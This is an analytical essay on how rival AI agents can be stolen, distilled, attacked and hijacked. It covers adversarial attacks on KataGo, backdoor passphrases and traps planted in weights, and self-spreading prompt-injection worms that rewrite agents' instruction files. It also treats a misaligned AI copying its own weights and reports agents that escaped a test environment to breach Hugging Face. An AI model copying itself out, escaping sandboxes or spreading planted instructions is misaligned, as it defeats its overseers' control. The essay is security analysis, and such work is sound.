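This is some of the best public evidence that attackers can reach weights, but it doesn't show that anyone copied a leading model. Fireworks mostly gives developers access to open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so its customers' loss would be whatever they had added. Fireworks also says the evidence points to "LLMjacking", in which intruders use a victim's AI services or chips and leave the victim with the bill. During the second breach, the intruders ran their own programs on the company's machines. They could reach model files, but they seem to have wanted computing power.

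### Distillation and the partial copy

Most of the copying that companies and governments complain about needs no break-in. In distillation, a student model is given many questions with a stronger teacher model's answers, and training adjusts the student's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as an ordinary way to transfer abilities to a smaller and cheaper model with little loss of performance. An outsider usually does worse than a developer distilling its own model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker can get and how much compute the attacker has for training.

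The outputs are especially useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, a rival that trains on the finished model's reasoning can skip much of the training that produced that model. In this training, developers reward a model for solving hard problems, then use what it has learned to train the next model, which can solve harder problems and so learn more.

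In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models at industrial scale since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged millions of exchanges with American models. They claimed that Moonshot alone drew on 18 of them. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also argued that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data gained through distillation. If that is right, the figure understates what it takes to catch up without a stronger model to copy from.

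The companies' own counts vary widely. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) cites Anthropic's February disclosure of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users in a July campaign. That campaign targeted reasoning that OpenAI hides. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

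These accusations come mostly from American agencies and from companies with a commercial interest in the matter. The Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data to support the most recent claims, which concern GPT-6 Astra. There is little doubt that distillation happens, but it is unclear how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from it.

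The result is a partial copy. Defense One (2026) quotes a White House memo of April 2026 saying that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the same memo as saying that they perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost. Both can be true because a student model can match its teacher on the kinds of task it was trained on and fall short on others.

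OpenAI tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps in copying its abilities, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The company trained two versions of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries that ordinary users get. The first usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of compute tested. With less compute, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking abilities, but these results suggest that hiding it would slow a rival rather than stop it, particularly one able to do the extra training.

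Defences against extraction are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports internal tests in which automated attacks tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attackers may find methods that the tests missed, and they can also move to another supplier. Anthropic's early estimate is that its tighter controls cut the data that distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. According to reports relayed by IBTimes UK, the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI.

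Between rival AI agents, distillation is weaker than theft of weights because it works only while the owner keeps answering the attacker. Companies sell answers to the public and cannot easily tell a rival from a customer, whereas an agent that works for one government can refuse to talk to strangers, or lie to them. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists steps from the US advisory, one of which is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Between agents at war, that harm might seem small, and a distiller would not know how much of its training data was false.

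### How long a stolen model stays useful

A thief with the full weights has none of these problems, but it still has to run the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he calls hastily written, Banerjee doubts that most thieves would gain much. He argues that a state such as Russia has too few chips to make money by selling access in competition with OpenAI. The weights would reveal the architecture but few of the methods used to build the model. And if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the best ones, a stolen model is worth little more than a free one.

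The value of a theft depends on how far behind the thief was. Stealing a model that Birch could have built itself in seven months saves it at most seven months, unless Birch uses the stolen model to speed up its own progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by roughly seven months on average since 2023.

The gap in compute is larger and less certain. In 2025 Epoch AI surveyed the world's AI supercomputers and found about 75 per cent of their computing performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a ratio of five to one. But the survey covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, and the industry has grown enormously since, so the table below also includes a wider gap. It applies this report's plain count to gaps of one, five and 16 to one. It assumes that the quality of both the owner's models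 and the thief's own models doubles every year, so a seven-month lag means a difference in quality of a factor of about 1.5.

| Owner's compute against the thief's | Balance of forces before the theft | Just after it | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 16 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 24 to 1 |

After seven months, the thief's own model has caught up with the one it stole, and the owner has a better one. If the two sides have equal compute, the theft temporarily eliminates the owner's lead. If the owner has 16 times as much, the thief is heavily outnumbered both before and after the theft, and its shortage of copies would matter even more under Lanchester's square law. To keep the benefit, the thief would have to steal again every few months, and an owner that discovers one theft will make the next one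 harder.

A thief that took the owner's methods could keep improving its AI without stealing again. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights, estimates that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. These methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The sequel identifies 44 ways to obtain them, and the experts it consulted rated spies and careless employees as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of capability. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the methods too.

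The same rate of improvement implies that stealing weights saves the most time for the rival with the least compute, which can also run the fewest copies of what it steals. Suppose that Alder and Birch know the same methods, and each puts all its hardware into training one model. If Birch has a sixteenth of Alder's compute, it can't train a model equal to Alder's current one until the compute needed has halved four times, which takes 32 months. If it has a fifth, it must wait about 19 months. Chinese developers' actual lag is much shorter than either figure. Developers don't put all their hardware into one model, and distillation and published research may also help those behind to keep up.

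The benefit of theft would last much longer if the stolen model sped up AI research itself. Banerjee's example is an unreleased model that makes its owner's research five times faster. If Alder has such a model and Birch does not, then after six months Alder has made 30 months of progress at the old pace and Birch has made six, so Birch's lag has grown from seven months to 31. If Birch steals the model at the start, it can in principle keep pace. Research also needs chips for experiments, so a rival short of compute would not get the full speed-up.

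This case is becoming more realistic. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Customers can already rent that model, so stealing it would mainly let the thief use it without limits or supervision. An unreleased model would be worth more to a thief, because rivals could not rent it.

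### Uses that need only a few copies

Counting copies is a poor way to measure force for some purposes, because extra copies add little to it. If Birch wants a flaw in the software that runs Alder's power grid, only one copy has to find it, and Birch can use the flaw until Alder repairs it. OpenAI defines a model at its Critical level as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

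Any state could obtain the hardware needed to start running a stolen model. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of ten chips that hold 200 gigabytes each, with some more needed for the work in progress, and one such group of chips can run many copies at once. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but a thief can train away the refusals and run the model unmonitored.

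Alder can reply that it has the same model and far more compute, so it can find the flaws first. Suppose the software has 100 flaws, Alder finds and repairs 95 of them, and Birch, with its few copies, has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. Birch then has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five that remain. Alder's prospects are probably better than that, because copies of one model tend to notice and miss the same things, so Birch's copies are likely to overlook the same flaws as Alder's. But the calculation leaves out the time Alder needs to repair the flaws it finds, and repairs to equipment like power stations are often slow.

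Other work, such as guarding every entrance to a network, flying a large fleet of drones or running thousands of research experiments, takes copies of the agent in proportion to the size of the task. A thief with few chips cannot do much of it. Whether theft is the gravest loss therefore depends heavily on whether a rare feat or sustained effort would decide the conflict.

Banerjee includes under theft the possibility that a misaligned AI copies its own weights to machines that its developer does not monitor. The AI would have to rent or seize hardware, so it might run only a few copies for a long time. The size of the danger would then depend even more on what a few copies can do.

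### The Soviet bomb

A rival can steal the basis of a state's power without touching its forces. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The United States lost no weapons, and its arsenal had grown to about 170 warheads by 29 August 1949. But on that day the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by testing its first bomb, a close copy of the American design.

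The United States was slow to notice the theft. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, and Klaus Fuchs did not confess to spying until January 1950.

Estimates of the time saved are modest. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), puts it at one to two years, and a committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that Fuchs and three other spies had together advanced the Soviet project by at least 18 months. Soviet physicists also had their own design, lighter and more powerful than the copy, which they tested in 1951. They spent time checking the stolen material because they could not simply trust it.

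The Soviet bomb project was held back by a lack of material rather than by the design. As Holloway describes, it needed large amounts of uranium, and reactors to turn some of it into plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, later told a colleague that the uranium Soviet teams seized in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year, so captured material helped roughly as much as the spies did. Someone who steals a model's weights similarly needs chips to run them, so a rival might want to steal or hijack computing power along with the model.

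Stolen weights can be used sooner than a stolen bomb design, but they also become outdated sooner. Fuchs passed on instructions, and the Soviet Union spent four years building the factories to follow them. A stolen model is already finished, so a thief with suitable chips can run it the same day and test whether it works. But it may be outclassed within a year, whereas a bomb of the 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1955.

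How long a theft stays dangerous therefore depends on whether the thief has to be ahead for the stolen ability to do harm. If Birch steals a model that is good at fighting Alder's copies, Alder can build a better one, and the theft loses most of its value even though Birch keeps the file. Alder can also repair the flaws its own model finds, or try to cut off Birch's supply of chips. But if the stolen model can help design a dangerous pathogen, Alder's later progress does not take that ability away, and Birch can wait years before using it.

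## Whether a stolen copy harms the owner it was taken from

Stealing Alder's weights raises Birch's force from 50 to 100 and leaves Alder with all 100 of its copies, but it can still harm Alder. Birch can study the model on its own machines for as long as it likes without Alder seeing. It can search for inputs that make the model fail and use them on Alder's running copies. It can also put the model in a situation that Alder is about to face and see how the model responds. If either works, each of Alder's copies becomes less effective against Birch.

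### Finding inputs that make the owner fail

The most thorough experiments on this question come from Go. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo did not change in response. Someone who had stolen a model's weights would have the same access and could also see the weights.

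The adversary plays bad Go and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo is harder to beat when it examines more positions, or "visits", before each move. With no search, it lost all 1,000 games against the adversary. At 4,096 visits, where it is already much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97 per cent of games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

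Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. An owner can evidently run a very strong model for years without knowing how to beat it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned how to exploit the weakness from records of the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Birch might likewise need the stolen model only to find a weakness, and could then exploit it without the model.

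None of this requires theft, since the adversary never had KataGo's weights. Anyone who could query Alder's model without limits could do the same. But Alder can log queries, limit them or refuse to answer strangers, and a thief with a copy avoids those controls. Theft therefore helps an attacker most when the agent doesn't serve the public.

If Birch fights with Alder's model, its copies have the same weaknesses as Alder's, and Alder can look for them too. Birch could keep fighting with its own model and only study the stolen one, but then its force stays at 50. If Birch found an input that disabled half of Alder's copies, each side would have 50, the same ratio Birch would get by running the stolen model on all its machines.

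### Whether retraining removes the weakness

Alder can retrain its model, and several people have tried to repair KataGo this way. Wang and colleagues tested the earliest attempts. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more ambitious ones in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For each defended version, the table compares the results of an existing attack with those of a new attack trained against that version.

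| Defence | Existing attack | New attack trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against ending the game too early | Won none of 1,000 games | Won 96 per cent at 4,096 visits |
| Some training on positions from the ring attack (network of May 2023) | Won none of 50 games at 32 visits | Won 47 per cent at 4,096 visits |
| More training of the same kind (network of December 2023) | Never won | Won 65 per cent at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536 |
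| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Won a few per cent of games | Won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits |
| A different network architecture | Won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits | Won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits |

The rule in the top row was a response to an earlier adversary, which tricked KataGo into ending games while it was behind on points. Training that adversary took only 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The figure of 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute where Tseng worked.

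The results for new attacks look bad for Alder, but in all of these tests the attackers could run the defended network while they trained against it. After a single theft, Birch has only the version it stole. Once Alder retrains, Birch is left with its existing attack unless it also steals the new weights or can query the new model freely.

However, KataGo's developer knew which attack to train against, and Alder may not. Tseng and colleagues found that, over the nine alternating rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them once they were known. So Alder's main problem would be not knowing which weaknesses Birch has found. It can run the same kind of search on its own model, probably with more compute than Birch, but the two searches might turn up different weaknesses.

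Evidence is mixed on whether an unrepaired weakness survives changes to the model. In Go, an attack that Wang and colleagues developed against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions. But the ring attack, trained only on KataGo, also beat two separate programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Even a 6.1 per cent success rate is dangerous if Birch can keep trying, because 50 independent attempts would give it about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

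*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that weaknesses discovered with full access to a base language model carry over best to models tuned from it. This suggests that ordinary retraining would leave Alder partly exposed. But *Snare* (2026) found that attacks hardly carried over in either direction between a base model and a lightly retrained version of it. *Snare* proposes a defence, so its result may depend on the particular retraining it used. The two findings also measure different things, because an attack can carry over better to a related model than to an unrelated one and still usually fail.

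Attacks also carry over between unrelated models, but less well. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), researchers wrote text that pushed a chosen item up a small open model's ranking, and it worked almost as well on three other open models. On GPT-5.1, a much larger closed model, the item's average position worsened from 3.37 to 5.76. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), some attacks developed on a model with half a billion weights also worked on one with eight billion.

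All of these experiments used models much smaller than the ones that rival agents would probably run. They also provide little evidence about the period just after a theft, when Alder's copies and Birch's have identical weights, so an attack developed on one doesn't need to transfer to a different model. Differences in the tools and memories around the model might still block an attack, but the model itself responds in the same way, apart from some randomness. The danger to Alder is therefore greatest between the theft and its next major retraining, which it has no particular reason to bring forward if it hasn't noticed the theft.

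Birch's compute matters here too. The searches in the Go experiments used between about a thousandth and about a quarter of the compute that went into the program under attack. A thief with few chips could run a search at the low end of that range, but for a leading AI model, a search at the high end would need far more compute than the thief has.

### Predicting what the owner will do

Running a copy to see what Alder will do next takes few resources, but how much it helps Birch depends on the kind of conflict. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move in advance.

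Suppose Alder sends a convoy down one of ten roads and Birch waits on one of them, as in a number-matching game from Kovařík and colleagues. If Birch picks the right road, it gains 1 and Alder loses 1. Otherwise, Alder gains 1 and Birch loses 1. If Birch can't predict Alder's choice, Alder does best by choosing at random. Birch is then right one time in ten, and Alder gains 0.8 per convoy on average. If Birch learns the road from a stolen copy, it wins every time and Alder loses 1 per convoy. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the simulated player never benefits from the simulation.

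Most conflicts leave some room for deals, and in those conflicts being readable can help an agent. Suppose Birch can lend Alder 100 units of computing time for a project that earns another 50. If Alder keeps its word, they split the 50 and each gains 25. If Alder cheats, it keeps all 150 and Birch loses its 100. If Birch can't read Alder, it refuses to lend, because Alder would do better by cheating, and both get nothing.

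Suppose Birch can find out what Alder will do by running a simulation that costs 7. If Alder never cheated, Birch would stop paying for simulations, and if Birch never ran them, Alder would always cheat. The two can settle in between, with Alder cheating 7 per cent of the time and Birch lending without checking one time in six. At Alder's rate of cheating, a simulation saves Birch 7 on average, exactly what it costs. At Birch's rate of unchecked lending, cheating earns Alder 150 ÷ 6 = 25 on average, exactly what honesty earns. Birch gains 16.25 on average and Alder gains 25, so both are better off than with no deal.

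Being readable can even help the owner at the thief's expense. In another example from the same paper, the simulated player can commit to a hard line. Suppose Alder can be firm or flexible, and Birch can press or yield. Alder does better by being flexible whatever Birch does, so Birch presses and gets 2, while Alder gets 1. But if Birch reads Alder's choice before moving, Alder can choose to be firm. Pressing would then get Birch nothing, so Birch yields and gets 1, while Alder gets 2. The old outcome can still occur unless Birch gains overall from reading Alder.

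Both sides can also lose when one can simulate the other. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who could each earn 100 from a joint business, with the money in an account that one of them protects with a four-letter password. The other won't try to guess the password, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison. But if it can easily simulate its partner choosing the password, it will steal the money. The partner expects this and never agrees to the business.

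The lending deal and the firm stance both depend on Alder knowing that Birch can read it. If the theft is secret, Alder has no new reason to be honest, and Birch only learns from the stolen copy that it shouldn't lend. In the convoy game, Alder loses whether or not it knows about the theft, but not knowing is worse because Alder won't think of changing how it chooses. A secret theft gives Alder the harms of being readable and few of the benefits. An owner that wants its rival to trust it could get the same benefits without a theft by offering to let the rival test its model.

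Cooperation is easier when each side can read the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each.

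In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz considered what happens if the players submit programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

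Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) discuss a less rigid program in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs also cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit them. The researchers found in their own experiments on the prisoner's dilemma that the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation was possible. They regard this partly as a danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work might collude instead.

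A single theft gives only one side this ability, because Alder cannot read Birch. Even if Birch runs the stolen model, the two agents are not identical programs, because what they do also depends on the orders each side gives its copies. If each side stole the other's model, the situation would be closer to Tennenholtz's setting. But it is much harder to prove things about large neural networks than about short programs, so each side would have to rely on running the other's model and watching what it does.

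### What the copy cannot show

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate. They point out that the simulated agent may differ from the one the simulator later meets, and that a capable agent may notice the simulation and behave differently. Stealing the weights partly solves the first problem, because code that an owner hands over could be fake, but the weights only partly determine an agent's behaviour.

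The running copies also have memories, orders and current information that a stolen file lacks. For example, the agent Ash removed people from a chat server, acting on a document linked from its memory, and nobody could have predicted this from its weights alone. So Birch has to guess what Alder's copies know and what Alder has told them to do. Small errors add up over a long conflict. If Birch predicts each of Alder's decisions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 35 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right.

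Predictions about specific plans will go out of date fastest. The way Alder's model tends to respond to threats and the offers it usually accepts may change little until Alder retrains it. Birch would probably learn more from the stolen copy about how to negotiate with Alder than about where Alder's drones will be next week.

Alder can also keep the weights from revealing its most important secrets. It can store passwords and battle plans in files that it changes often, and the partner in the password game would be safe if it drew the password from a random generator. This gets harder if the model learns while it works or has trained on its owner's internal documents. Banerjee notes that a thief could then extract some of the owner's secrets by questioning the model.

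Randomness is Alder's best defence in the convoy game. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. If a player draws each move at random and the simulator cannot predict the draw, the simulation shows only that each move has a one-in-three chance, which does not help the opponent. Alder could draw its road in the same way and go back to gaining 0.8 per convoy. It should not leave the choice to the model, which may choose some roads more often than others, because Birch could discover this from the stolen copy. If the model chose one road 30 per cent of the time, Birch could wait there, and Alder's average gain would fall to 0.4.

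The same randomness can remove the benefits of being readable. In the 2024 paper's version of the lending game, the lender gains on average as long as the borrower is honest more than about 83 per cent of the time. A borrower that can randomise has no reason to be more honest than that. The lender then earns too little to cover the cost of simulating, so it stops simulating and the deal falls through. Cooperation becomes possible again if the lender can choose to trust the borrower only partly, which earns less but also risks less. The borrower then has a reason to be honest about 88 per cent of the time, because below that level the lender would switch to partial trust.

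### Marked and booby-trapped weights

A stolen model can also be a risk to the thief. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. If a suspicious model appeared in public, the developer could enter the phrase to check whether the model was its own. He assumes the thief publishes the model or sells access to it, and Birch might do neither. But Birch's copies may have to read messages from outside, for instance in negotiations, so Alder might still be able to test them. If the test were positive, Alder would learn of the theft and could then retrain its model and start randomising.

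Alder could go further and plant a trap instead of a marker, so that every stolen copy fails when it receives a certain signal. In another post, Banerjee cites a similar attempt with weapons, Operation Merlin, in which the CIA fed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Banerjee doesn't discuss whether it slowed Iran down. The CIA passed on those designs deliberately, whereas Alder would have to wait for a thief. Birch can test a stolen model far more quickly than Soviet physicists could check a stolen bomb design, but ordinary tests may not reveal a fault that only the signal triggers.

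The possibility of a trap would probably not stop Birch from using the stolen model. Suppose Birch sees a 20 per cent chance that Alder can disable every stolen copy. If it runs the stolen model on all its machines, its average force is 80, compared with 50 if it keeps its own model. Judged by average force alone, it should reject the stolen model only if a trap is more likely than not. But it would have a one-in-five chance of having no force at all. If it ran each model on half of its machines, it would have a force of 75 without a trap and 25 with one. If it used the stolen model only for study, on machines that receive no messages from Alder, the trap would hardly matter.

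A trap is also dangerous for Alder. Unless Alder keeps a clean version for its own use, all its running copies contain the same fault, and Birch has the weights and plenty of time to look for the signal. If Birch finds the signal, it can use it to disable Alder's forces. A marker is much safer, because a rival that discovers the passphrase can do little more than identify the model.

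## The case that hijacking shifts the balance most, and whether control can be held

A hijacked copy of Alder's model is already running and has Alder's passwords, its current orders and a place in its network, all of which a stolen copy lacks. People who consider hijacking the most serious compromise can point to this difference as well as to the count of forces, since seizing a copy changes the gap between the two sides by twice as much as destroying one.

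Hijacking also isn't limited by the attacker's own compute, as theft is. In the earlier example, where the owner had 16 times the thief's compute and a model 1.5 times as good, theft reduced the owner's lead from 24:1 to 16:1. Hijacking 2 per cent of the owner's copies, along with their machines, would reduce it as much, and hijacking 48 per cent would make the two sides equal.

The count leaves out much of a hijacked copy's value. If one of Alder's copies holds the passwords to the power grid, Birch can log in by commanding that copy. With only Alder's weights, Birch would have to find a flaw in the grid's software.

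The other copies may also trust the one that Birch has seized. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested this with an agent that could only handle files and messages. After the researchers compromised it, it passed planted instructions to an agent that could run any program, and the second agent carried them out. An attacker could therefore start with Alder's least protected copy and still reach the most important ones.

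### Instructions, accounts and machines

An attacker can take command of an AI agent's copies through the instructions that a copy reads, the accounts and keys that direct many copies, or the machines that the copies run on.

| Where command passes | What the attacker commands | What the owner keeps | How the owner finds out | How the owner retakes command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions a copy reads | Usually one copy, within its permissions | Weights, accounts and machines | Odd actions or messages in the copy's logs | Restart the copy from clean files |
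| Accounts and keys | Every copy and tool that the key opens | Weights and machines | Logins from strange places, unexplained bills, orders that nobody gave | Cancel the key and issue a new one |
| Machines | Everything that runs on them, including any keys they hold | Physical possession, and weights stored elsewhere | Network traffic or power use, measured from outside | Cut the power and reinstall the software |

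Detection gets harder when the attacker controls the machines, because the attacker can alter the logs that would reveal it. Retaking command can also fail at any level. If Birch seizes the account that issues Alder's keys, it can cancel the keys of Alder's own administrators. If Birch captures a drone and tows it away, Alder can no longer cut the drone's power.

A hijack at one level often leads to a hijack at another. A copy of the agent that follows planted instructions may hand over a key, which may give the attacker access to a machine.

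### How often planted instructions work

Success rates for prompt injection vary widely with the agent's setup. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to adopt a new role, such as sports analyst. With no safeguard, the attack worked in 98 per cent of 50 runs. Telling the agent what not to do reduced the success rate only to 94 per cent. When the researchers also told the agent what to do in response, the attack never worked.

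These figures are a poor guide to the strongest current models, because the researchers mostly used older or smaller ones. The web test also used one fixed wording, and an attacker who varied it might get past the best safeguard. Repetition alone can be enough. In a separate test with several cooperating agents, a request failed in all five runs, but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times.

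A single hijacked copy matters much more if it can hijack others. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading hijack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent reads a set of text files whenever it starts a session and treats them as its operating instructions. In the attack, a compromised agent induces another agent in the same chat channel to add hostile text to its own files. The second agent then follows that text every time it starts a session and passes it on.

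The researchers ran 2,250 trials on isolated test machines, using five language models, three ways of delivering the text and three kinds of hostile task. They counted a trial as a success only if the text stayed in the victim's files, the task ran after a restart, and the victim tried to infect others. Overall, 63 per cent of trials succeeded, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax M2.5. The most effective way to deliver the text was an add-on package that one agent recommended to another, which succeeded in 82 per cent of trials.

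The infection also spread without further help from the attacker. In tests that followed chains of up to five agents, it reached an average of 4.8 agents through the add-on route and 3.0 through direct messages. In all 90 trials that tested restarting the agents, the hostile text was still in the files after five restarts.

Zha and Wang got similar results on three other open-source platforms, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on repairs. After one message from an outsider, the hijack spread with no further human action along chains of three agents on each platform, and along another chain that crossed platforms. Both language models they compared, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but these are older, small models, and Zha and Wang withheld most of their detailed measurements.

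Neither experiment included human users who might have noticed the strange messages, and neither attacked copies of a leading model guarding a rival's network. The results apply best to an owner whose copies read each other's messages and can edit the files that hold their instructions.

### Stopping the spread

Good defences exist for these particular attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, an isolated space for the agent to work in, stopped the infection completely. The system discards any file changes made there when the session ends, so the hostile text never reaches the agent's permanent files. But none of the 50 configuration files they found online, from active installations and users' backups, had the sandbox turned on.

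Weaker measures did not stop the infection. Restricting which programs the agents could run stopped the hostile tasks, but agents went on infecting each other at nearly the same rate, so an owner who checked only for harmful actions would have found nothing wrong. Written warnings in the agents' instructions helped somewhat, and the most specific ones cut the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent.

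Zha and Wang's defence also blocked every chain in their own tests. It stops an agent from rereading files that contain untrusted text while the agent has dangerous powers, and removes those powers after the agent reads something from outside. Both restrictions could hinder Alder, since an agent that guards a network has to read hostile material and act on it. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) gives one measure of how much a defence can hinder an agent. It reports that an agent with CaMeL, a defence that prevents untrusted text from controlling an agent's sequence of actions, solved 77 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended one.

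Cleaning up infected copies is not enough if they can catch the infection again. Zhang and colleagues modelled 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others in every round. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents each round, between 37 and 58 per cent would remain infected, depending on the language model. If each agent contacted only one other, the same rate of cleaning would end the outbreak. The model is simple and treats every agent as equally connected, but it suggests that Alder should limit which of its copies can write to each other.

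### Taking accounts and machines

An attacker can gain from hijacking without any interest in the owner's plans. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec ran in 2026, which looked like an AI service left open to the internet. Criminals sent it their full instructions, which told the model to find targets, break into them, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Fireworks AI suspected the same kind of hijacking, called "LLMjacking", in its own breaches, but here the criminals wanted the victim's model to plan and run the attacks.

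If the service had been real, its owner would have paid for the computing, while the criminals stayed anonymous and avoided the bans that AI companies impose on customers who misuse their models. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most only looked for exposed services or tried stolen keys, and a decoy cannot show how often such attempts succeed against real owners. But the requests do show that an unprotected model is likely to attract attackers.

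In this kind of hijack, the criminals can give the model work but don't get the owner's weights or its running copies. If Birch used 20 per cent of Alder's capacity this way, Alder could run 80 copies instead of 100 and Birch could direct 20 more. That would shift the balance as much as seizing 20 copies, but Alder could end it by cancelling the key.

In nearly all known hijacks the attacker is human. A rare exception occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the model host Hugging Face. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems and a limited amount of private data. The agents got into OpenAI's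 own systems too and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent pass messages through an unauthorised system and found models reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June pointed to the same message system, but the staff who handled it decided not to stop the tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that its response was inadequate. The owner of a hijacked force may therefore see the signs and still fail to act, particularly if each sign looks minor.

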